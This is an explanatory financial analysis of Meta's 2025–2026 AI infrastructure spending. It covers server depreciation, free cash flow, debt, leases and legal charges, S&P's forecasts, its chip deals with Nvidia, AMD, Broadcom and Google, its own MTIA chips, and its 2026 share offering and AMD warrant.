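| 4 years | $1.00 million | $15.0 billion |
| 5 years | $0.80 million | $12.0 billion |
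| 5.5 years | $0.73 million | $10.9 billion |

Meta has lengthened its estimate of how long its servers last more than once. According to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, Meta used 4 to 5 years in 2023 and 5 years in 2024. The latest change, to 5.5 years, cut depreciation by $2.92 billion in 2025 and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share. Meta (2025) had predicted that depreciation would fall by about $2.9 billion. Without the change, Meta would have had the same servers and spent the same cash on them, but its 2025 net income would have been about 4% lower.

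A GPU may not be worth running for 5.5 years. To last that long, a rack installed in mid-2026 has to stay in use until the end of 2031, and Nvidia already plans two generations after Rubin. An old GPU can still do useful inference after newer ones take over training, but Meta is short of electricity, so every old rack it keeps running uses power that a more efficient one could use. If Meta scrapped the $4 million rack after four years, it would still have to subtract about $1.1 million of the cost from profit.

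Most of the 2026 spending has not yet been deducted from Meta's profit. In the second quarter, Meta spent $31.1 billion and recorded $6.4 billion of depreciation and amortization (a similar charge for intangible assets). These charges reached $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, and will rise again as unfinished data centers open, because depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use.

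### Cash, borrowing and leases

Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, which Meta counts as purchases of property and equipment plus principal payments on finance leases. Meta's free cash flow fell from $52.1 billion in 2024 to $43.6 billion in 2025. In 2026 it was $12.4 billion in the first quarter, $0.8 billion in the second and minus $2.1 billion in the third.

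The third-quarter figure implies that operations brought in about $32.8 billion in cash, slightly more than in the second quarter, so free cash flow turned negative because Meta spent more. If operations bring in the same amount in the fourth quarter and Meta reaches its spending range, free cash flow will be between minus $16 billion and minus $26 billion. Holiday advertising should improve that result somewhat.

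Meta isn't close to running out of money. It had over $82 billion in cash and marketable securities after the third quarter (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), partly because it borrowed and cut what it returns to shareholders. Its long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $58.7 billion a year later and $83.7 billion in June 2026, after it raised about $30 billion in late 2025 and another $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It bought back $26.3 billion of its shares in 2025, all before October, and none in the first half of 2026. It still pays a dividend of about $1.35 billion a quarter.

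Meta's long-term debt doesn't include its leases, which are growing faster than the debt. In September, Meta had $355.7 billion in leases that had not yet started. A lease lets Meta use a building without paying for its construction, but commits it to paying rent for as long as 30 years.

In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a joint venture to develop Hyperion, the Louisiana campus, for about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta will rent the buildings from the venture, initially for four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years, so it may owe the venture a payment if it leaves early and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount.

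Meta's accounts for late 2025 show $2.55 billion in cash from a "Venture distribution", presumably from this venture. The venture's construction costs don't count as Meta's capital expenditure, but the rent will reduce Meta's operating cash flow in later years. The venture pays for buildings, power and cooling, so any GPUs Meta buys for Hyperion come out of its own budget. Meta has since expanded its plans for the campus to $50 billion, well above the venture's original cost.

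S&P Global Ratings treats leases much like debt. On October 30 it kept Meta's credit rating at AA-, its fourth-highest grade, but changed the outlook from stable to negative (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn*). S&P put Meta's leverage, which is adjusted debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, at about 0.1 in 2025. It expects leverage to pass 1.0, the threshold for a possible downgrade, as early as 2027. A downgrade would probably raise Meta's borrowing costs.

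### Legal costs

Meta's legal costs are now large enough to compete with its AI budget. In the third quarter it recorded a charge of about $9.9 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over ten years, depending partly on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. Meta had already recorded $2.4 billion of legal charges in the second quarter.

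Meta faces a more urgent threat to its cash from the $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge ordered on October 21 over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal, so it may pay much later or much less. At $4 million a rack, $25 billion would buy 450,000 GB300 GPUs. Meta also has more trials over young users in the coming months.

These charges make it harder to judge how AI spending affects profit. Operating income fell 37% in the third quarter, to $13.0 billion. Without the settlement, it would have been $22.9 billion, an increase of about 11%. But revenue rose 26%, so Meta's profit margin would still have shrunk from 40% to 35%.

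### Is the spending paying off?

"Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said in Meta's third-quarter results in October. The best evidence is in advertising, where Meta showed 10% more ads that quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Together, these increases account for nearly all of its 26% growth in ad revenue. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* attributed an earlier 10% rise in ad prices mostly to better ad performance, and argued that AI makes each ad worth more to advertisers by improving targeting.

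Meta also expects AI to reduce some costs. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said the Muse models analyzed posts and ads better than earlier systems, at less than a fifth of the cost per item, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Those results came from offline tests, and Meta hasn't disclosed whether its live services have achieved the same savings.

Meta's revenue growth could pay for a lot of hardware. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $40.6 billion higher than in the same months of 2025. Depreciation on $60 billion of servers, at $10.9 billion a year, would equal a little more than a quarter of that increase. But Meta doesn't report how much of the growth comes from AI, and more users and a strong advertising market would also raise revenue.

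Excluding $13.5 billion of legal and severance charges, Meta's expenses also rose by about $31 billion in the same nine months, or roughly 76 cents for every extra dollar of revenue.

S&P's main doubt is about Meta's income from sources other than advertising. Meta's competitors can rent computing power to AI companies and other businesses, while Meta relies on better ads and on new products such as Muse. S&P said it is "unclear" when these will bring in more than their rising costs (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks*). A Meta spokesperson replied that AI was already improving engagement and returns for businesses.

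Meta's accounts support S&P on this point. Advertising provided nearly 98% of revenue in the second quarter. Other revenue from its apps was $1.0 billion, less than one-thirtieth of that quarter's capital expenditure. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in its first month and a half, and about a quarter of them used it on a given day. Meta has discussed charging for subscriptions, transactions and business services, but hasn't reported any revenue from Muse.

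Investors have reacted badly to several of Meta's spending plans. The shares plunged in October 2025 after Zuckerberg said Meta wanted to be sure it was "not underinvesting", as Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported. They fell more than 6% in after-hours trading when Meta raised its forecast in April 2026, according to WTOP (2026). In October 2026 they rose more than 5% after the results, then ended the next day down 7%. Phillips interpreted the fall as growing concern about data center spending. That is plausible, but the New Mexico penalty was also new and may have contributed. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may turn out to be wrong.

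### Forecasts for 2027

Meta hasn't given a capital expenditure forecast for 2027. In October, Li said the company was at an early stage of its budget planning, and Meta wrote that it expected "to continue investing aggressively". Rijo and Estrada reported S&P's forecasts:

| Year | Capital expenditure | S&P's previous forecast | Free operating cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $140 billion | Not available | −$22 billion |
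| 2027 | More than $225 billion | $163 billion | −$71 billion |
| 2028 | $252 billion | $178 billion | −$39 billion |

S&P raised its forecasts partly because Meta had disclosed so little about its plans, so the forecasts aren't based on a known budget. Meta already has $121.4 billion of contractual commitments due in 2027, which suggests another expensive year, although some of that is for rented cloud capacity and other operating costs.

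If S&P is right, Meta will spend more than $617 billion over three years. If 43% of that goes to servers and network equipment, as the 2025 accounts suggest, and Meta depreciates the equipment over 5.5 years, yearly depreciation would reach about $48 billion. Meta's total operating income in 2025 was $83.3 billion. Advertising growth at its current rate could probably support the 2026 budget, but supporting more than $225 billion a year would require either several more years of such growth or substantial income from Muse.

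The cash shortfalls in S&P's forecast total $132 billion, about $50 billion more than Meta's cash and securities in September. Meta could borrow more, or sell shares from the new non-voting class it announced in October. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026), Meta said in a filing to shareholders that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

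## Why does Meta also buy and design other AI chips?

Meta runs AI on its own chips and on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. Having alternatives helps it negotiate prices and get more hardware, and a specialized chip can do some jobs more cheaply than a GPU. But each new chip needs its own software and testing, and Meta has spent heavily on designs it later cancelled or that suited only some of its teams. It still trains its largest models on Nvidia GPUs.

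### The AMD agreement

On February 24, 2026, a week after the Nvidia announcement, AMD and Meta announced a plan to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs. AMD (2026) called the agreement "definitive", which normally means both sides have signed final terms. AMD didn't disclose a price, a yearly schedule or an end date.

Meta was already using millions of AMD's EPYC CPUs and large numbers of its MI300 and MI350 GPUs. For the first gigawatt, AMD is making a custom GPU based on its newer MI450 architecture. It will go into Helios, a rack-scale system the two companies developed through the Open Compute Project. A Helios rack has 72 GPUs, like Nvidia's NVL72, along with AMD's CPUs and data processing units, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*.

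The agreement also covers CPUs. Meta will be a lead customer for Venice, the sixth generation of EPYC, and for Verano, a later chip that AMD is designing to do more work per dollar and per watt. Both use the x86 instruction set, so Meta is still investing in x86 while it adds Arm servers.

If AMD's GPUs, like Nvidia's, each need 1.8 to 2.5 kilowatts with everything included, 6 gigawatts would power 2.4 million to 3.3 million of them. The "millions" in Nvidia's deal implies at least two million chips, which is fewer. However, 6 gigawatts is the most Meta might deploy, and the companies didn't announce a minimum.

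AMD had promised to start shipping in the second half of 2026. By October 27, Meta had installed Helios racks and was testing them, according to an AMD statement reported in *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026). *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta* (Dina, 2026) quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, describing Helios as "now running at Meta". Racks also run during a test, so her words don't necessarily mean that Helios already serves Meta's users. AMD expects a wider deployment in the near future but gave no date or number of systems, according to *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026). At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, the first gigawatt would fill about 5,600 racks, so AMD may still have nearly all of it to deliver.

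Meta uses AMD's older GPUs today, and 杨 lists model training, ranking and recommendations among their uses. AMD's EPYC CPUs also support the dedicated computers behind Muse agents, so Meta already has a supplier for the work Nvidia hopes to win with its Vera CPUs.

### The custom MI450

The custom GPU is a gamble on one kind of workload. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that it has half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks of the standard MI450. Each stack also has eight layers of memory instead of twelve. If the layers hold the same amount of data, the memory per GPU is:

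1/2 × 8/12 = 1/3 of the standard version's

The custom chip is meant to provide more CPU power for each unit of GPU power. Recommendation models store embeddings for users, posts and ads in huge tables and look up small, scattered pieces of them, which takes a lot of CPU work. Large language models need a lot of fast GPU memory, so for them the custom chip lacks much of what makes the MI450 attractive.

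Ma and colleagues wrote that Meta's recommendation teams chose the design before TBD Lab, which builds Meta's most advanced models, could have a say. They expect the lab to prefer Nvidia's Rubin, which would reduce AMD's sales to Meta, and they urged Meta and AMD to switch to the standard MI450. Their article relies partly on unnamed insiders and is openly hostile to Meta's infrastructure managers. Still, AMD confirmed in October that a custom GPU was coming, so Meta apparently hadn't abandoned the idea. The racks in testing may use a different version, because AMD said Meta would deploy the custom GPU in the future.

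### Nvidia's and AMD's commitments compared

| | Nvidia | AMD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of measure | "Millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | Up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs |
| Duration | Multiyear, no end date | Multi-year, no end date |
| Disclosed value | None | None |
| First delivery | Meta already had Blackwell systems in February 2026; Rubin was "arriving soon" at Prometheus in October | Due in the second half of 2026; Helios racks in testing by October 27 |
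| Conditions | None disclosed | Meta earns a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares if it meets purchase and other targets |

Unlike the Nvidia deal, the AMD deal is stated as an amount of power rather than a number of chips. Power is a convenient unit for a deal that covers chips AMD hasn't finished designing, and it lets Meta match its purchases to the electricity it expects to have.

The first gigawatt is the firmest part of AMD's announcement, with a named product and a shipping date. AMD disclosed more about the conditions of its deal than Nvidia did, but no public document shows that Meta must buy the full amount from either company.

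### Meta's own chips

Meta calls its chips MTIA, short for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. It introduced them in 2023 and uses them only for its own work, while Google and Amazon offer theirs to cloud customers, according to TechSpot. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) reported that the company had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. They have mostly run inference for ranking and recommendations.

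On March 11, 2026, three weeks after the Nvidia announcement, Meta presented four newer generations. The last column of the table shows memory speed relative to the MTIA 300, calculated from the increases Meta gave.

| Chip | Main purpose | Status in March 2026 | Memory speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | In production | 1.0 |
| MTIA 400 | Generative AI and recommendations | Lab tests finished, not yet in data centers | 1.5 |
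| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 | 3.0 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment planned for 2027 | 4.5 |

The faster memory should mainly speed up decoding, when a model writes its answer. Meta wrote that the MTIA 450's memory would be much faster than that of "existing leading commercial products". But Rubin has since shipped with much faster memory than Blackwell, so much of the advantage may be gone by the time Meta deploys the MTIA 450.

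Meta plans a new chip about every six months. A chip often takes two years to go from design to production, and AI models can change a lot in that time. To move faster, Meta builds each chip from chiplets, separate pieces of silicon that it can replace one at a time. The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also fit the same racks and network. A rack of 72 MTIA 400 chips can use a cooling system that doesn't need liquid pipes in the building, so Meta can put it in older data centers.

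In a shorter announcement of the four chips, Meta (2026) also claimed that designing the system for its own workloads makes MTIA "much more cost efficient" than general-purpose chips. A chip that handles fewer tasks could plausibly need less silicon, but Meta didn't support its claim with prices.

### Broadcom's role

Meta develops its MTIA chips with Broadcom, an American chip company that works on their design, their packaging (the assembly of silicon and memory into a finished part) and the networks that connect them. On April 14, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that the two companies would develop several more generations of the chips. The agreement includes a commitment of more than one gigawatt, which Meta called the first phase of a multi-gigawatt rollout.

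Meta's partnership with Broadcom runs through 2029 and will include chips made with a 2-nanometer process, one of the most advanced available, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) described the partnership as worth billions of dollars but gave no exact figure.

Meta has reduced its dependence on Nvidia partly by relying more on Broadcom, whose chief executive, Hock Tan, had been on Meta's board for two years. Meta said Tan would leave the board because of the size of the Broadcom deal and advise the company on its chip plans instead. That removes a conflict of interest from the board, but Meta will still get advice about custom chips from the head of the company that sells them.

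### Cancelled and suspended projects

Meta meant Olympus, its most ambitious chip, for training AI models. By February 27, 2026, The Information had reported that Meta had scrapped it because of design problems and was moving to a simpler chip (Çıtak, 2026, *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks*).

Ma and colleagues report that Meta bought Rivos, a chip startup, for more than $2.5 billion in 2025. Rivos had a design that programmers could use more like an Nvidia GPU, and Meta planned to use it in Olympus. They write that Meta then cancelled Olympus because the design was too ambitious and the software was far from ready. Meta later laid off about 30% of the Rivos engineers who had joined the company.

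The purchase also gave Meta the ability to manage manufacturing and testing without a partner like Broadcom. Ma and colleagues estimate that Meta could have built a team for this from scratch for around $100 million a year. At that rate, $2.5 billion would have paid for 25 years. This comparison probably understates what Rivos was worth, since Meta also got its designs, but Meta isn't using them in any chip due soon. A new project with Rivos technology, called Phoebe, is due to tape out in 2028, which is when engineers would send the finished design to the factory. The chips would come later.

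In June 2026, Korean media reported that Samsung had suspended work on a custom chip for Meta at Meta's request (Farooqui, 2026, *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung*). The reason is unclear, and so is the chip's importance to Meta's plans.

The main MTIA series shows less sign of trouble. In July, Reuters reported that Meta would put an MTIA chip into production in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*). Meta declined to comment. In mid-September, Meta was testing the MTIA 450, which it calls Arke, and still planned to deploy it in 2027 with another chip, Astrid, according to *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (The News International, 2026). That matches the March roadmap's "early 2027", although "2027" leaves room for a delay of some months.

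### Google's TPUs

The tensor processing unit, or TPU, is Google's own AI chip. Meta was in talks about using TPUs when it announced the Nvidia deal, and by October 2026 it was serving AI models on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

The terms for Google's TPUs are much less clear than those for AMD's chips. Apart from its headline, the article describes the TPUs only as "in production at Meta", which would also be true if Meta rented them in Google's buildings. This matters because Meta could end a rental more easily, and it would have to find its own power and space for chips it bought.

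The best-documented part of Meta's relationship with Google is the software. Meta created PyTorch, the framework that most AI developers use, while Google built its TPU software around another framework, JAX. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes their open-source project to let PyTorch run directly on TPUs. Before that, SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for serving models, needed JAX to use a TPU. With the new versions, developers can mostly avoid rewriting their models.

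*Optimizing Muse Spark Open on TPU v7 with SGLang-TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), a November post on PyTorch's blog, describes tuning Meta's Muse Spark Open model for Google's latest generation of TPUs. The post is weak evidence of how Meta uses TPUs, because outside developers can also run the model.

TPUs may be a good bargain for inference. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, reported that TPUs running Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 GPUs. But the test used eight-bit numbers, so it didn't include Nvidia's faster four-bit arithmetic. It also covered only single questions and answers, while an agent's work involves many steps and a much longer history. Rubin could change the comparison again.

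### CPUs from Arm and Amazon

Meta's deals with Arm and Amazon are for CPUs, which compete with Nvidia's Grace and Vera and AMD's EPYC more than with GPUs. Meta is developing its CPU with Arm in what TechSpot described as a custom-chip partnership. Amazon normally offers its Graviton CPUs through its cloud, so Meta is presumably renting the tens of millions of cores it plans to use.

Adding a CPU supplier is easier than adding a GPU supplier because Meta can reuse the software it has already ported to Arm. AI chips have no shared instruction set like Arm's, so each design needs its own low-level software.

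### What Meta gains from several suppliers

When it announced the AMD deal, Meta (2026) wrote that diversifying its suppliers would make its infrastructure "more resilient and flexible", but didn't mention prices. Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) lists lower costs and less reliance on outside chipmakers among the aims of Meta's MTIA chips.

Using other chips could help Meta bargain with Nvidia. If Meta spends $40 billion to $67 billion on Nvidia products in 2026, a 5% discount would save it $2.0 billion to $3.4 billion. To get a discount, Meta has to show that it could buy elsewhere, which means already having its models working on another chip. That may justify developing TPU software even if Meta buys few TPUs. But Nvidia has plenty of other customers for its racks, so it may have little reason to cut prices. Meta might do better to ask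 for earlier deliveries or more time to pay.

Buying from several suppliers also gets Meta more chips, at least in the short term. Meta has to compete with Nvidia's other customers for Rubin GPUs, and it can add chips from AMD and Broadcom to whatever Nvidia supplies. This gives Meta only limited protection against shortages, because all three suppliers depend on TSMC for their most advanced chips and on the same few makers of fast memory. An earthquake in Taiwan or a memory shortage would affect all three.

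Limited electricity weakens the argument further. Almost any working AI chip is useful to Meta if it has spare power and can't get enough Nvidia GPUs. But Meta's engineers have described electricity as the tighter limit. If they're right, a less efficient chip takes power that a better one could use, so Meta should care more about how much work a chip does per watt than about how many chips it can get.

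Matching chips to tasks is probably the best reason for a company of Meta's size to buy and design other chips. Its recommendation models run constantly and have different hardware requirements from chatbots. Meta argues that ordinary GPUs are built for the hardest job, training large models, and are often less cost-effective for inference. A chip without some training features could save money each time someone opens Instagram.

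An unnamed bank expects MTIA to save Meta $8.5 billion in 2027, according to Duprey (2026) in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*. That would be a little under 4% of the $225 billion that S&P expects Meta to invest that year, and more than three times the cost of Rivos. Meta's deals with Nvidia and AMD seem to contradict Duprey's claim that the company is betting its "entire AI infrastructure strategy" on its own chips.

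### What the variety costs

PyTorch hides many differences between chips, but it relies on lower-level software written for each kind of chip. This includes compilers, which turn a model into instructions for the chip, and kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation as fast as possible. Nvidia's GPUs use its CUDA software and AMD's use ROCm. For MTIA, Meta had to build its own compilers, debugging tools and library for communication between chips.

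Suppose a new kind of chip needs 500 engineers at $500,000 a year each, or $250 million in total, and costs 20% less than Nvidia hardware with the same performance. The break-even point is:

$250 million ÷ 20% = $1.25 billion a year

Meta saves money if it replaces more than $1.25 billion of Nvidia purchases each year. That amount is probably only 2% to 3% of its spending with Nvidia, so the cost of software alone is a poor reason for Meta to stay with one supplier, though it could easily be decisive for a smaller company. That cost is probably also falling, because Meta now uses AI agents to write some of its kernels.

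Idle chips could cost more. A company with one kind of GPU can move any chip to whichever job needs it, but a specialized chip may have nothing to do when demand for its own job drops. For chips with the same peak performance, the specialized one breaks even when:

its share of time in use = its relative cost × the Nvidia GPU's share of time in use

If Nvidia GPUs are busy 80% of the time, a chip that costs 20% less for the same performance has to be busy at least 64% of the time to do as much work per dollar. For a TPU with 50% more performance per dollar, the best TPU result, the minimum is about 53%. Meta reduces the risk of idle MTIA chips by preparing production models to run on both MTIA and GPUs, so it can shift work between them. The custom MI450 would be harder to reassign if the language-model teams don't want it. Meta is also preparing to sell computing power to outside customers,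 but Ma and colleagues doubt that those customers would want the MI450 either.

Custom designs can be expensive even when the chips come from Nvidia. Meta added extra CPUs to its Catalina rack, mainly to benefit recommendation models. Ma and colleagues calculated that Catalina costs 14% more to own and run than the standard GB200 rack, and reported that all of Meta's GB200s used this design. They treated the racks as language-model hardware, so their calculation mostly leaves out any benefit to recommendations. But Meta returned to Nvidia's standard layout for the GB300, which suggests that its engineers no longer thought the change was worthwhile.

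Every new design also has to be tested before Meta can rely on it. The MTIA 400 had passed its lab tests in March but wasn't yet in data centers, and Helios was still in testing eight months after the AMD announcement. Meta's strategy is meant to make its supply more secure, but repeatedly changing plans can make it less secure. According to Ma and colleagues, some suppliers now give priority to Amazon's and Google's designs because Meta has cancelled so many of its own.

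### Did the Nvidia deal cast doubt on MTIA?

Early in 2026, some analysts doubted that Meta would continue with its own chips. Meta had just agreed to buy millions of GPUs from Nvidia and up to 6 gigawatts of them from AMD, and the news about Olympus followed. Molla reports in *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip* that Tan tried to reassure investors on an earnings call, disputing "recent analyst reports" about Broadcom's work for Meta. Tan had an obvious interest in reassuring them, so Meta's later decisions are better evidence of its plans.

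Meta's decisions are evidence against the doubts about its own chips for inference and recommendations. Within two months of the Nvidia announcement, Meta had published a roadmap of four chips and committed to more than a gigawatt with Broadcom. The Broadcom commitment is stronger evidence than the roadmap because it would be more expensive to abandon. In September, Meta was still testing the next chip on schedule.

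The Nvidia deal still leaves room for MTIA. Meta wants 14 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2027, according to The News International, and Stanciuc reported that it aimed to roughly double its capacity. If these are the same target, Meta plans to add about 7 gigawatts. Two million Nvidia GPUs would need 3.6 to 5 gigawatts, so the first gigawatt each from AMD and Broadcom would just about fit as well. MTIA would still be a small part of the total, since Broadcom's first gigawatt is about 7% of 14 gigawatts.

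People who doubted Meta's chips were closer to right about training. Meta cancelled Olympus, the chip it had designed for training, and is optimizing the MTIA 450 and 500 for inference first. It describes training generative models on MTIA as a future use. It is hard to tell whether the cancellation led Meta to order more from Nvidia, because the companies must have been negotiating before it became public. Ma and colleagues expect Meta to keep its current chip architecture through the MTIA 600, and some people inside the company think Phoebe could be cancelled too.

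## Why are Nvidia and AMD buying Meta shares?

Nvidia and AMD probably want to keep a major customer well funded and stay on good terms with it. Nvidia gave no specific reason when it announced its $3 billion investment. The investment equals about 2% of Meta's 2026 capital expenditure, so it can't explain much of Meta's demand for chips. A separate AMD warrant, which could give Meta up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, may have a much larger effect on what Meta pays for its hardware.

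### Meta's share sale

On October 26, 2026, Meta announced that it would issue new stock for the first time since 2013 (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). Its investments now cost more than its operations bring in. Meta enlarged one of the plan's three parts when it set the final prices that night.

| Part | First plan | Final terms | When Meta gets the cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
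| Class A common stock | $22.5 billion | $25 billion, at $625 a share | By November 19, 2027 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion, at $50 per depositary share | When the sale closes |
| Nonvoting Class C stock | Up to $60 billion | None yet | 2027 at the earliest |

News reports give different totals depending on whether they include the Class C shares and whether they use figures from before or after pricing. The first two parts came to $35 billion at first and $37.5 billion after pricing. Including the Class C shares raises those totals to $95 billion and $97.5 billion. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026) uses the $97.5 billion figure.

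Preferred stock normally pays a fixed dividend and ranks ahead of common stock if the company fails. "Mandatory convertible" preferred stock must turn into common stock later, usually after about three years. Meta is selling it as 250 million depositary shares, each representing one-twentieth of a $1,000 preferred share. Delaying conversion postpones some of the dilution, which is the drop in existing shareholders' percentage ownership when a company issues new shares.

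Meta plans to sell the Class C shares through an "at-the-market" program, selling them gradually on the exchange at the current price. The shares have no voting rights, so selling them won't weaken Zuckerberg's control. They should start trading in the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026). But Meta hasn't agreed terms for the program, as EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026) notes, so well over half of the $97.5 billion is still a plan.

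Investors ordered about five times as much common stock as Meta was selling, according to *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购*, an article by 杨 that cites Bloomberg. The 15 largest buyers received about 70% of the shares. The price of $625 was 2.7% below the previous Friday's close, a fairly small discount for such a big sale. By Tuesday evening, however, the shares had fallen to $620.

### Why the cash comes later

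Meta is selling the common stock through forward sale agreements, contracts to deliver shares at a later date for a price set now. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) describes the arrangement, which works like this:

1. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, or their affiliates, borrow up to 40 million existing Meta shares from other investors.
2. Underwriters sell those shares to the public at $625 each. The buyers pay immediately, but Meta receives nothing.
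3. On one or more dates up to November 19, 2027, Meta issues new shares to the banks and receives about $24.9 billion.
4. The banks can use the new shares to repay the investors who lent them the old ones.

The $24.9 billion is about $622.50 a share, so the banks and underwriters keep roughly $2.50 on each. The final amount may differ because contracts like this usually adjust the price for interest and dividends.

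Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities in September, so it doesn't need the money right away. A forward sale lets it fix the price now and put off the dilution until it issues the shares. If the share price rises before then, Meta will receive less than the market price.

The delay also affects the chipmakers' investments, because they expressed interest in buying this common stock. If Nvidia bought $3 billion of it in October, the money went to the banks' side of the arrangement, and Meta may not receive the corresponding cash until late 2027, after it has paid for its 2026 hardware and much of its 2027 hardware.

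### What the chipmakers promised

Nvidia wrote on October 26 that it "will invest $3 billion in Meta's equity offering". AMD's promise to invest $1 billion became public the next day. At $625 a share, Nvidia would get 4.8 million shares and AMD 1.6 million. Meta has about 2.5 billion shares, so Nvidia would own less than 0.2% of the company, far too little to influence how Meta chooses its suppliers.

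Meta was more cautious in its own filing. It said Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had given "nonbinding" indications of interest in buying up to a combined $5 billion of Class A stock, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026). Meta didn't divide the amount among the three, and it warned that any of them might buy a different amount or none. Companies commonly use such wording before a public offering because investors can't make a final purchase until there is a price, so it doesn't suggest that Nvidia was reconsidering.

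The $1 billion reported for Broadcom's investment is an inference. Deutscher subtracted Nvidia's $3 billion and AMD's $1 billion from the combined $5 billion and concluded that Broadcom would buy the rest. That is a reasonable guess, but $5 billion was a maximum, so Broadcom may have bought less.

It isn't clear whether any of the three completed its purchase. Meta expected the common stock sale to close on October 29. Nvidia's latest reported quarter ended on October 25, one day before the announcement, so its spending figures for that quarter can't include the Meta shares. The purchase could first appear in its figures for the quarter ending in January 2027. Orders were five times the supply, so the banks had to give most investors less than they asked for, and they may have cut the chipmakers' orders too.

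### AMD's warrant

AMD already had a much larger financial arrangement with Meta. When the two companies announced their chip deal in February 2026, AMD gave Meta a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each once certain conditions are met. Buying all of them would cost Meta only $1.6 million.

Meta earns the AMD shares in portions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Meta and AMD's $100 billion deal* (2026), the first portion depends on AMD shipping one gigawatt of GPUs, and the rest follow as shipments rise to the full six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach certain levels, including $600 by 2031 for the last portion. It was far below that in February.

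If Meta meets every condition and AMD's shares are at $600, the warrant is worth:

160 million × ($600 − $0.01) ≈ $96 billion

The size of this discount can only be estimated, because AMD hasn't disclosed the price of the GPUs. Its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, expected revenue of "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". The table compares the $96 billion with three possible totals for six gigawatts, the first of which comes from the Tom's Hardware headline.

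| Meta's total payments to AMD | Payments per gigawatt | Full warrant as a share of payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $17 billion | 96% |
| $180 billion | $30 billion | 53% |
| $240 billion | $40 billion | 40% |

On the first assumption, Meta would get its GPUs nearly free. But these percentages are maximums, because the warrant reaches $96 billion only if AMD's share price rises a great deal. If Meta saw a one-in-four chance of that in February and ignored the smaller payoffs along the way, the warrant was worth about $24 billion to it, or 13% of $180 billion, which is still a generous discount on hardware.

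The warrant acts as an uncertain discount that AMD gives in shares. US accounting rules also generally treat stock given to a customer as a discount, so the company must subtract the stock's value from revenue unless the customer provides something separate in return. The company measures that value on the day of the grant and factors in the chance that the customer never earns the stock, so AMD would subtract far less than $96 billion.

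AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution. The 160 million shares equal about 10% of AMD's existing shares, so the deal has to raise the company's total value by more than 10% for those shareholders to come out ahead. The Meta orders could plausibly do that, partly because other customers may be more willing to try AMD's GPUs once Meta has made them work at scale.

On a call about the deal, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked AMD's management why it was giving away equity to win orders if demand for its chips was so strong. Lisa Su replied that Meta was "making a big bet" on AMD, and that AMD would gain revenue and more mature software in return. She described the warrant as an "aligned incentive structure", since Meta earns the full amount only if AMD's shareholders have also done very well.

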